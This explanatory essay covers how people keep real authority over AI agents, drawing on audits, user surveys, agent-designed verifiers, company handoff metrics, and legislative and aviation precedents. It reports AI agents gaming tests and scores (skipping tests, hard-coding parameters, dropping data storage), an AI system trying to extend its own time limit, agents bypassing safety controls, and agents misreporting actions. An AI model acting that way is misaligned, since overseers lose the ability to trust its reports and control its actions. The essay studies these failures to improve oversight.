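In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. Tracking software had already estimated every fly's speed in every video frame. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its final figures fell within the range the benchmark allowed, so it passed.

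When the researchers audited the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher, Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". For example, if three flies move at 10, 12 and 14 millimetres a second, the middle fly's speed equals the average of 12. If the next three move at 6, 12 and 24, the average is 14, but the middle fly's speed is still 12.

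People set the goal and wrote the test here, but the agent chose the method, which the test did not cover. The audit also suggests a better test. If the benchmark required the two averages for each fly, a program could catch this shortcut on every later run.

Auditing takes time, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to identify the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two city names. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 29 minutes to read the messages.

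The laboratory's example of monitoring is a quick check that a person can make partway through an analysis, because it does not watch its agents continuously. In another task, the agent has to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). Ryo plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something went wrong before the labelling began. Ryo also likes to separate stance from swing with a simple speed cutoff, because a person can see on the plot whether it makes sense. A trained classifier would also be acceptable, but harder to inspect.

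Python numbers the first frame 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent passes frame numbers between the two languages without adjusting them, every label is off by one frame, but the plot still looks plausible and so doesn't reveal the error.

### How much of the method to write down

The team disagreed about how much to steer the agent. A *minimal* prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the output the team wanted. A *maximal* prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent would only assemble what the scientists had already worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

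Rachel's worry applies mainly to testing, because a benchmark that supplies the method no longer measures whether the agent can find one. In ordinary work, a scientist who supplies the method keeps that decision, but spelling out every detail takes effort and can remove most of the benefit of delegating. People will therefore leave out parts of the method, and the agent will choose those parts for them, as it did with the flies.

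Steering can fail even when people write the limit down. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran, but the limit was in code that the system could change. When experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

These cases come from a team whose job is to look for agents' mistakes. People who just want a result would probably have accepted the fly analysis.

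### A database that stopped storing data

In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and it passed its tests. The account is second-hand. Lorica recalls the case in two sentences from an earlier post, without saying who ran the agent or what the tests were, so it is an illustration and not strong evidence. It is plausible, though, because storing data takes time, and anyone who asks for a faster database assumes it will still store data.

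*There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* gives Luu's first-hand account of a milder case. An agent spent a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns, using a public set of speed tests. It fitted the program so closely to those tests that the gains did not carry over to other searches. Luu then warned the agent that there was a second set of tests it could not see, and the agent made its improvements more general. The program then did tolerably on the hidden tests, although it still did not beat an established program on them.

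Lorica also describes a project in which people put the essential requirement into the verifier. The program lean-zip compresses files, and a formal proof in Lean establishes that decompressing a compressed file always returns the exact original. Agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. No agent could gain speed by losing data, because the proof would have failed. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust version took 5.77 seconds. Some other programs were faster than both. The proof did not cover memory use, and lean-zip used more memory than the programs it was compared with.

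### What users notice

Reports from users cover far more cases than these, but in much less depth. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user had not expected or wanted, even if it finished the job, and excluded complaints that an agent was not capable enough. An AI classifier found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 kinds.

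Seven of the failure types, which make up half of all the failures, directly concern whether a person's decisions hold once the agent starts work.

| What the person relied on | What the agent did | Failures | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| An agreed plan | Departed from it | 763 | 11.5% |
| The scope of the task | Did work outside it | 498 | 7.5% |
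| Being asked first | Took a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| A safety control | Bypassed it or switched it off | 88 | 1.3% |
| A test or measure | Passed it without achieving its purpose | 127 | 1.9% |
| The agent's report | Reported actions it never took | 679 | 10.3% |

The sixth row includes the same kind of failure as the database. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. Another measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customers' problems, and the agent marked problems as resolved before the customers confirmed this.

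These counts do not show how common each failure is, because people post about the failures they notice and find annoying. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample. Users can see when an agent has skipped a test, but they may not notice a problem when it passes a weak one.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents. Each person read about five kinds of failure, so between 14 and 17 people rated each kind. Fifteen of 17 had encountered an agent that agreed with them against the evidence, but only four of 17 had encountered one that passed a check without serving the check's purpose. People expected the kinds they rated as more serious to be harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 (where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This may partly reflect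 imagination, because people who thought a failure plausible but had never encountered it rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had.

Memory is also a poor source of information about failures. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After people read concrete scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each kind. A company that asks its staff how their agents go wrong will get a short list unless it prompts them with examples.

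People who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of the remedies they proposed). But after an agent had gamed a measure or misreported its work, people tended to lose trust in the verifier or the agent's report and go back to checking the output by hand. One user, whose agent had gone beyond the task, now reads every set of changes before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

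### Loss of skill through use

Checking by hand works only if the person still knows the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which Passi co-wrote with Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, argues that prolonged use of AI erodes this knowledge, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate get less practice looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. As these skills weaken, they rely more on surface signs, such as fluent writing. If developers train agents on people's approvals, the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which weakens people's judgement further.

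The paper cites research in which experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The Reddit reports of broken plans and the database case show how each assumption can fail. The paper also cites findings that skilled programmers relied too much on agents when they worked in an unfamiliar programming language, that people who wrote essays with an AI model showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who wrote without one, and that users report struggling to stay engaged.

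This evidence supports the claim that people make less effort better than the claim that they lose skill. Weaker brain connectivity during a task suggests that people are doing less of the mental work at the time, but they might do it well the following week. Developers who trust a passing test may be saving effort rather than forgetting how to read code. Fatigue can develop within an hour and disappear with rest, whereas a skill fades over months and takes practice to rebuild. To show that skill has faded, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before and after a long period of use. The paper lists loss of skill among the documented effects but does not say how large it is.

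The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The survey by Mittal and colleagues gives the objection some support, since people who had experienced a failure found it easier to notice and often had a practical fix, though they may also simply have grown used to it.

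If the argument is right, the people who write the tests may gradually lose the knowledge to write them well, which adds to the problem that Bainbridge's work poses for upstream control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. In the invoicing case, the manager could work out twenty bills by hand each quarter, including some from a month when a tax rate changed. This would take a few hours and would both keep the manager's knowledge fresh and check the program.

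### Agents that write the verifier

Some systems hand over the choice of test as well. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research system with an autonomous mode that starts from a goal in plain language. It then goes through seven steps, with no person involved:

1. A *scout* agent searches public lists of open problems and picks one. It records the best known result, and writes a verifier program, a starting solution and at least four test cases with known outcomes.
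2. A fixed program called the *kernel*, which no agent can change, runs the verifier on those cases. The verifier must give the right values for the valid ones, and must not reward the invalid ones.
3. An *auditor* agent checks that the problem is still open and the record up to date. It then tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier will accept, and the kernel tests each of them. If one gets through, or the auditor objects, the scout has to repair the task.
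4. The kernel installs the task and logs the approval as automatic. Outside autonomous mode, a person has to approve a verifier that an agent has written.
5. Other agents search for a better solution.
6. A *checker* agent receives the problem and the best solution, but never sees the verifier. It writes its own check, and the kernel compares the two results.
7. A last agent writes a report that states exactly what the system does and does not claim.

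Ganesan ran this mode three times in October 2026. In the first run, the scout chose a problem about error-correcting codes. The goal was to find the largest set of 16-digit binary strings that remain distinguishable after any two digits are deleted. The scout cited a paper with a record of 215 strings, but the auditor found a set of 223 on a public leaderboard and rejected the task. Without that check, the system could have rediscovered a public result and reported it as new. After the task was repaired, the search found no set larger than 223.

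The second run went wrong in a way that no check caught. The problem was to sort 31 items with a fixed sequence of comparisons, using as few as possible. The record was 180. The scout meant to give higher scores to shorter sequences, but it entered the two ends of the scale in the wrong order. The score for a sequence of v comparisons was therefore

(v − 175) / (186 − 175)

when it should have been

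(186 − v) / (186 − 175)

| Comparisons | Score the scout intended | Score the system used |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (worse than the record) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 180 (ties the record) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 179 (beats the record) | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The auditor had tried 23 ways to cheat the verifier, and all of them failed. The kernel and the auditor had tested whether the verifier could tell valid sequences from invalid ones, but not whether it scored better sequences higher. The auditor read the scale as the scout had meant it. The agent that wrote the report noticed that two figures disagreed but did not work out why. The search found no valid sequence of 179, only one that failed on a single input. If it had found a valid one, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report.

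Human approval might not have prevented this. Ganesan had reversed a scale in the same way when writing the verifier for a chip-design task, but noticed and cancelled the run before any agent started. Ganesan proposes having the kernel confirm that better test cases get higher scores, which would protect every later run, whoever writes the verifier.

Ganesan still wrote the goal, launched each run and set a spending limit of $30. In the second and third runs, Ganesan also named the table of records the scout had to choose from. Most importantly, Ganesan designed the seven steps, which determine what any verifier must pass before the system relies on it. This is still upstream control, because a person decides how agents must check the test, even though a person no longer approves the test itself.

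All three autonomous runs tied existing records, at a total cost of $27.42. The system set new records, including four on open problems in quantum information, only in campaigns where Ganesan chose the problem, wrote the verifier and updated the agents' notes between sessions. Three runs are too few for a fair comparison, and the second and third tried to beat records that had stood since 2017 and 1998.

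Ganesan's own verifiers also had weaknesses in their scoring, which agents exploited four times. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. Agents got the parameter count down to one by writing four other parameters into the code as constants. In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the trick in their own notes or reports before Ganesan found it in the scores, so reading those notes is an easy extra check.

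### Setting direction and authorising decisions

Ganesan's problems have answers that a program can check. AI companies are also delegating research for which no such program exists. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) ask how outsiders could tell how far this delegation has gone in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research. They distinguish two kinds of decision. *Direction-setting* means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. *Authorization* means approving decisions that would be serious or hard to reverse if wrong, such as releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

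A company can keep formal authority over a decision but lose real authority over it. Suppose a research director signs off every release, but AI agents decide which safety experiments to run. The director sees only the evidence that the agents chose to collect, so real authority over the release may lie largely with the agents.

Pistillo and colleagues find that people at the leading companies still set the broad direction and make the major decisions. Review has moved much further towards AI. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them.

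The evidence that agents are starting to set direction is less clear. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that it completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the output. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and Anthropic described direction-setting as the only meaningful role a person played. Pistillo and colleagues count choosing experiments as part of direction-setting, so by their definition the agents had already taken over some of it. Anthropic evidently uses the term for something broader, such as choosing the question.

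They propose that companies report a set of measures to the government.

| Function | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Review | Share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people; time from an agent's action to a fix |
| Direction-setting | How independently agents work on each type of task; computing power they may spend on experiments without asking |
| Authorization | Which decisions the company reserves for people; share of planted flawed proposals that staff overrule; every case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

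For direction-setting, they want companies to point out any line of research in which AI leads every task, because an average wouldn't show this. If AI leads 26% of tasks, it could be leading about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or all the tasks in about a quarter of the projects and none elsewhere. In the second case, some projects would have no person leading any part of them.

How long a fix takes matters because an agent can keep acting until somebody stops it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 records a week, they would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags, although a company would presumably speed up in an emergency.

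### Planting flawed proposals

The most direct test of whether people are really making the decisions they sign off on is to give them a deliberately flawed proposal and record whether they overrule it. Pistillo and colleagues propose this partly because people tend to approve what their agents recommend, as the analysts did in 86% of their choices about method. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto its officers' X-ray screens. Pistillo and colleagues know of no AI company that has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

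The measure would also work for upstream documents, such as test plans. A colleague could give the invoicing manager a plan whose 5,000 invoices include none from a month with a rate change. If the manager signs it, the company learns about the gap before a customer does.

Someone who rejects every proposal overrules 100% of the flawed ones, so the company must also record how often people reject sound proposals. Major decisions are rare, so the samples are small. If staff overrule eight of ten planted proposals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Staff who expect a test may look harder than usual, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work. The tests also include only flaws that the people planting them have thought of.

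When every option is defensible, as in the analysts' choices about method, a company can't measure deference by planting flaws. It would need something like the coin-toss experiment.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting errors in agents' everyday work and giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss too many. It warns that managers could misuse the results to rate their staff. Repeating these tests over months could also help show how much skill people lose when they only supervise agents. A company could have half of its reviewers do some of the work by hand each week while the rest only supervise, test both groups when they are rested, and see whether the gap between their scores grows.

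## What legislatures and aircraft regulators learned about delegating

Legislatures and safety regulators had more decisions than they could review long before AI companies did. The United States Congress and the Federal Aviation Administration mostly decide who may act, by what procedure and on what evidence. Congress does this instead of approving each rule that federal agencies write, and the FAA does it instead of checking every calculation behind a new airliner. Both approaches are close to upstream control.

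The experience of legislatures and aircraft regulators can show how people lose influence over decisions they still have the right to make, and which safeguards have failed before. It cannot supply error rates for AI agents. Unlike those agents, officials work at human speed and have careers to lose. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake where a group of officials would make different ones. And governments mostly investigate disasters, so the best-documented cases are a poor guide to how often delegation works.

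### When the superior has not looked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how formal authority, the right to decide, can separate from real authority, the actual influence over a decision. A superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some would do serious harm. Each can investigate, which takes time and effort. If the subordinate learns the facts, he proposes the project he likes best. If the superior has learned them too, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could do harm and his favourite is usually worth something to her.

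Let E be the probability that she is informed and e the probability that he is. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth a share α of that on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term comes from the decisions she settles and the second from the ones he settles. Suppose that B is 1, he always learns the facts, and she investigates one decision in ten, so he in effect settles the other nine. The table shows what ten decisions are worth to her.

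| Decisions she investigates | Decisions he settles | Value to her if α = 0.8 | Value to her if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

She signs all ten decisions in every row, so her signature doesn't show who made them. Signing without reading does her little harm when the two want nearly the same thing, but a lot of harm when they don't.

The model also explains why a sensible manager checks a capable subordinate less. If she learns the facts she gets B, and if she doesn't she still gets αeB on average, so learning them is worth (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, that is 0.6B if the subordinate finds the facts half the time and only 0.2B if he always finds them. People who approve a capable coding agent's prompts without checking them may be making the same calculation. But the model takes α as given, and a manager doesn't know it for an AI agent.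 Training against a faulty verifier can lower α while improving the agent's skill and record, so a manager who reasoned this way would check less when α had fallen.

An overloaded superior finds it harder to investigate each decision, so she investigates fewer of them, and real authority shifts to her subordinates without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this, because a subordinate works harder on his proposals when he expects them to be accepted. This part of the theory is the least likely to apply to AI, since a coding agent has no obvious reason to try harder when its manager is busy.

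An uninformed superior still has some power. In one variant of the model, she refuses to sign until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful projects. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can check herself. The invoicing manager could likewise refuse a new billing program until the agent supplies a proof, not just a written assurance, that the program never deletes a customer record.

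The timing of supervision also matters. Company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it, and so do outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished. A manager who doesn't review an AI system's work until it has changed several thousand lines of code is in the same position.

Aghion and Tirole also describe *contingent delegation*, where the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can reverse the decision afterwards. Reversal is costly, so she reverses only the worst decisions. If recalling a month's invoices costs £5,000, a manager who finds £2,000 of wrong charges will let them stand, but one who finds £20,000 will recall the invoices. The power to undo an agent's work therefore protects against large errors but not small ones, however good the monitoring is.

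### Patrols and alarms

American agencies issued 3,410 new rules through the usual public procedure in 2015, about 30 for every law Congress passed (Yackee 2019, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*). By one estimate, a person would need more than three years to read all the federal regulations in force.

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that Congress was supervising its agencies in a way overlooked by the many critics who believed it had given up. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In a *police patrol*, members of Congress go looking for trouble. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings as examples. With a *fire alarm*, members wait until someone affected by an agency's decision complains, and then investigate.

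In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins explains that politicians prefer alarms because they spend no time on searches that find nothing, they know that the complaint matters to somebody, and they can take credit for the remedy. McCubbins also thinks that alarms are likely to secure more compliance than patrols. But the first three reasons explain why alarms suit politicians, and a system that saves them time and pleases voters can still miss a great deal.

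An alarm depends on somebody noticing the harm, knowing whom to tell and having a reason to report it. In the invoicing case, a large customer whose bill is £3,000 too high will complain. One whose bill is £3 too high probably won't check, and one whose bill is too low has no reason to say anything. If the tax shortcut undercharges everyone after a rate rise, the first complaint may come from the tax authority. A company that relies on complaints therefore also needs some patrols, such as checking a sample of bills each month, to find errors that customers benefit from or don't notice.

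The alarm also has to lead to a remedy, and McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that supervision after the fact often fails at this step. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president prefer pollution limits of 20, 30 and 40 units respectively, and settle on 30. The agency sets 36 instead. The House and Senate want to go back to 30, but the president vetoes the correction because 36 is closer to 40. The new limit stands, even though everyone can see that the agency broke the agreement. An agency that stays within the range of its masters' preferences is safe from correction, at least if they interact only once and Congress cannot override the veto.

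A manager with sole charge of the billing program can restore the old version. This is harder when several departments have a say. After the new program has run for three months, the team that pays for computing time may have budgeted around the savings and resist a correct but slower version.

### Control through procedure

For this reason McCubbins and colleagues expect legislators to act before the agency does. Congress can write the result it wants into law, or control how the agency decides if the facts are too uncertain or changeable for it to know what result it wants. They had argued in 1987 that procedures can steer an agency towards the decisions the law's sponsors would have made, without the sponsors having to watch the agency or even know what it is doing.

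The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 shows the general pattern. An agency announces a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and has to connect its decision to the evidence. The announcement gives politicians time to object before the new rule becomes the status quo. Congress can add requirements that favour particular groups, which political scientists call *deck-stacking*. From 1969, for example, agencies had to assess the environmental effects of their projects, which let environmental groups join decisions earlier and sue over them.

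The burden of proof is the procedural device most like a verifier. It determines what happens when neither side can prove its case. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to show that it is safe and effective, and the drug stays off the market until it does. Under a 1976 law on chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical was dangerous, so chemicals could be sold without proof that they were safe. By the late 1990s, according to McCubbins, the agency had been unable to regulate any of the roughly 50,000 chemicals within its remit except those that posed an imminent risk. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency now has to reach a finding on each new chemical before a company can make it.

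Anyone who writes a verifier makes the same choice, often without noticing. The rule "Ship the change unless a test fails" treats the agent's work like a chemical, and the tax shortcut goes through because no test covers it. The rule "Ship a change to the tax code only with evidence that bills stay correct on any date a rate might change" treats the work like a medicine. The second rule will delay some sound work, so a manager would want to reserve it for parts of the program where a wrong result would do serious harm.

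A legislature can also delegate more control than it intends through the procedures it sets. Congress made the Consumer Product Safety Commission responsible for proposing safety rules, but required it to use outside groups to write them and gave it too little money to pay for the work. Only groups willing to bear the cost took part, mainly consumer organisations and manufacturer-sponsored testing bodies. The commission kept its formal role, but these groups supplied much of the rules' content. A manager who has no time to write tests and lets the agent write them is in a similar position.

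### Whether procedure works as intended

Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested deck-stacking, the idea that procedure keeps an agency loyal to the groups a law is meant to favour. Congress had changed how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. Some doctors, such as those in family practice, stood to gain, and others expected their fees to fall. Balla examined how the agency writing the detailed rules responded to doctors through the notice and comment process. If deck-stacking works, the agency should have responded more to the intended winners.

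The agency responded more to the doctors who expected to lose. Balla concludes only that this procedure did not work as a way for Congress to control the agency. Congress may have steered it by other means, and one reform of one programme can't refute the whole theory. But the result is a reason not to judge a safeguard by the intention behind it. The comment process was open to everyone, and people about to lose income have a strong motive to use it well. That may explain the result, although Balla's finding doesn't establish it.

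Officials also learn the procedures that bind them. In *Bending the Rules*, Bell reviews Rachel Potter's research on what she calls procedural politicking. Potter found that agencies manage the rulemaking process to keep the president, Congress or the courts from intervening. Scholars had long assumed that agencies also soften their rules to avoid trouble with those bodies. The AI Scientist did something similar but cruder when it tried to extend its own time limit. The officials' methods are harder to deal with because they may break no rules.

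Congress and presidents have supplemented procedure with direct review. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the text of significant rules, including those with an effect of $100 million a year or more on the economy. Yackee reports that in one dataset the office sent back about 75% of draft proposals with suggested changes. The text of contentious rules between 2005 and 2011 changed by 18% on average during final review. These figures suggest that approval can remain more than a formality when reviewers see hundreds of items a year and have the staff to read them. They don't prove that the rules got better, however, and critics find the process opaque.

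The reviewing office, not the agency that wrote the rules, also decides which ones count as significant. AI agents, by contrast, often have to judge for themselves whether an action is serious enough to escalate. Even though the office decides, some scholars suspect agencies of shaping rules to avoid review, but the evidence is mixed.

According to McCubbins, delegation becomes abdication when the two sides want different things and the superior has no effective check on the subordinate. Delegation can succeed if the superior can tell good actions from bad, through experience or others' reports, or if the subordinate has an incentive to consider the superior's interests. That incentive is hard to rely on with an AI agent whose training rewarded whatever its verifier passed, so success depends mostly on the superior's knowledge. The aviation regulator lacked that knowledge in its largest recent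 failure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of American airliners, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised Boeing's unit of about 1,500 such employees. The FAA decided which parts of a design to examine itself and which to leave to the unit, and it could take back work it had delegated.

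The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. As first designed, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It used one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. The FAA had at first kept approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing's unit.

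Three official inquiries found gaps in the FAA's knowledge of MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with one another, so few people could see what the whole system did. The majority report of the House transportation committee found in September 2020 that FAA officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that it now worked at low speed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

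An especially important assumption in the assessment was that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. According to the House report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the FAA.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off the flight-control system MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and 346 people died in the crashes. The FAA had signed the certificate, but people inside Boeing had made the important choices, using information the FAA lacked. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Boeing held the real authority.

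The first crash was also a fire alarm, but it did not lead to a fix in time to prevent the second. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a correction, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared new software, but the second crash came three months after the estimate.

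Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation and changed the terms.

| Weakness before the crashes | What the 2020 law requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing's unit approved assessments that rested on untested assumptions about pilots | The FAA must validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the approval of critical design features |
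| Important facts about MCAS did not reach the right officials | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including on systems that act without a pilot's command |
| Boeing chose the people who acted for the FAA | The FAA must approve each of them |
| Employees who acted for the FAA reported pressure from their managers | Interference with their work can bring a civil penalty |

The first row is the most useful for AI. Congress asked the regulator to examine the assumptions behind Boeing's calculations, not to redo them. Similarly, the invoicing manager could be asked to check whether the 5,000 test invoices include a month with a rate change, which the manager could do in an hour without reading any code.

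The FAA also went back to approving outputs. From late 2019 it inspected each new 737 MAX and issued its airworthiness certificate, a task it had previously shared with Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA's approval of every aircraft had not prevented this, because the bolts sit behind the cabin wall and a final inspection does not uncover them. In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue some certificates again, in alternate weeks.

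Boeing had commercial reasons to keep pilot training short and its staff had withheld facts, so part of the remedy was to protect honest employees and punish interference. This part is hard to apply to AI because nobody can fine an agent. The disclosure rule carries over better, because a company can log what an agent found in its tests and send the failures to somebody who did not commission the work.

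### Article 14 and the duty to oversee during use

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An ordinary billing program would not normally be one. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to do five things:

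- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Controlling the mandate alone could not satisfy this. An employer that set the criteria and tests for a recruitment agent but had nobody able to override its decisions or stop it would fail on the fourth and fifth points, however careful its documents were. The article requires measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, not approval of each output. An employer could probably comply by writing a good mandate, having a person check a sample of the agent's decisions, and keeping a working power to reverse them, although courts have yet to settle how much checking is enough.

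Remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, do need output approval. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An employer using an AI recruitment agent would then have up to sixteen more months to comply.

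### Laws that assume people can do the job

Ben Green's 2022 study *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* predates the Act's adoption and today's agents. Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some asked for human involvement to be meaningful. The evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies expected, since they tend to defer to algorithms or override them for bad reasons. The policies also made it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency and the vendor could point to the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

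Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, much as a drug maker must show that a medicine works before selling it. The public would then have a say before the system went into use. The AI Act goes part of the way. Its article on oversight requires that overseers be aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but awareness is a weak protection, and the article doesn't require anyone to show by experiment that overseers catch the system's errors. The planted-error tests that Pistillo and colleagues propose would supply that evidence.

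A December 2023 ruling by the European Court of Justice moved European data protection law closer to testing who makes a decision in practice. The law restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a lender's signature is not enough to take the score outside the rule. Someone still has to establish how strongly the lender relied on the score, and the lender's own staff may not know. The analysts who followed Claude Code's coin toss mostly presented its arguments as their own.
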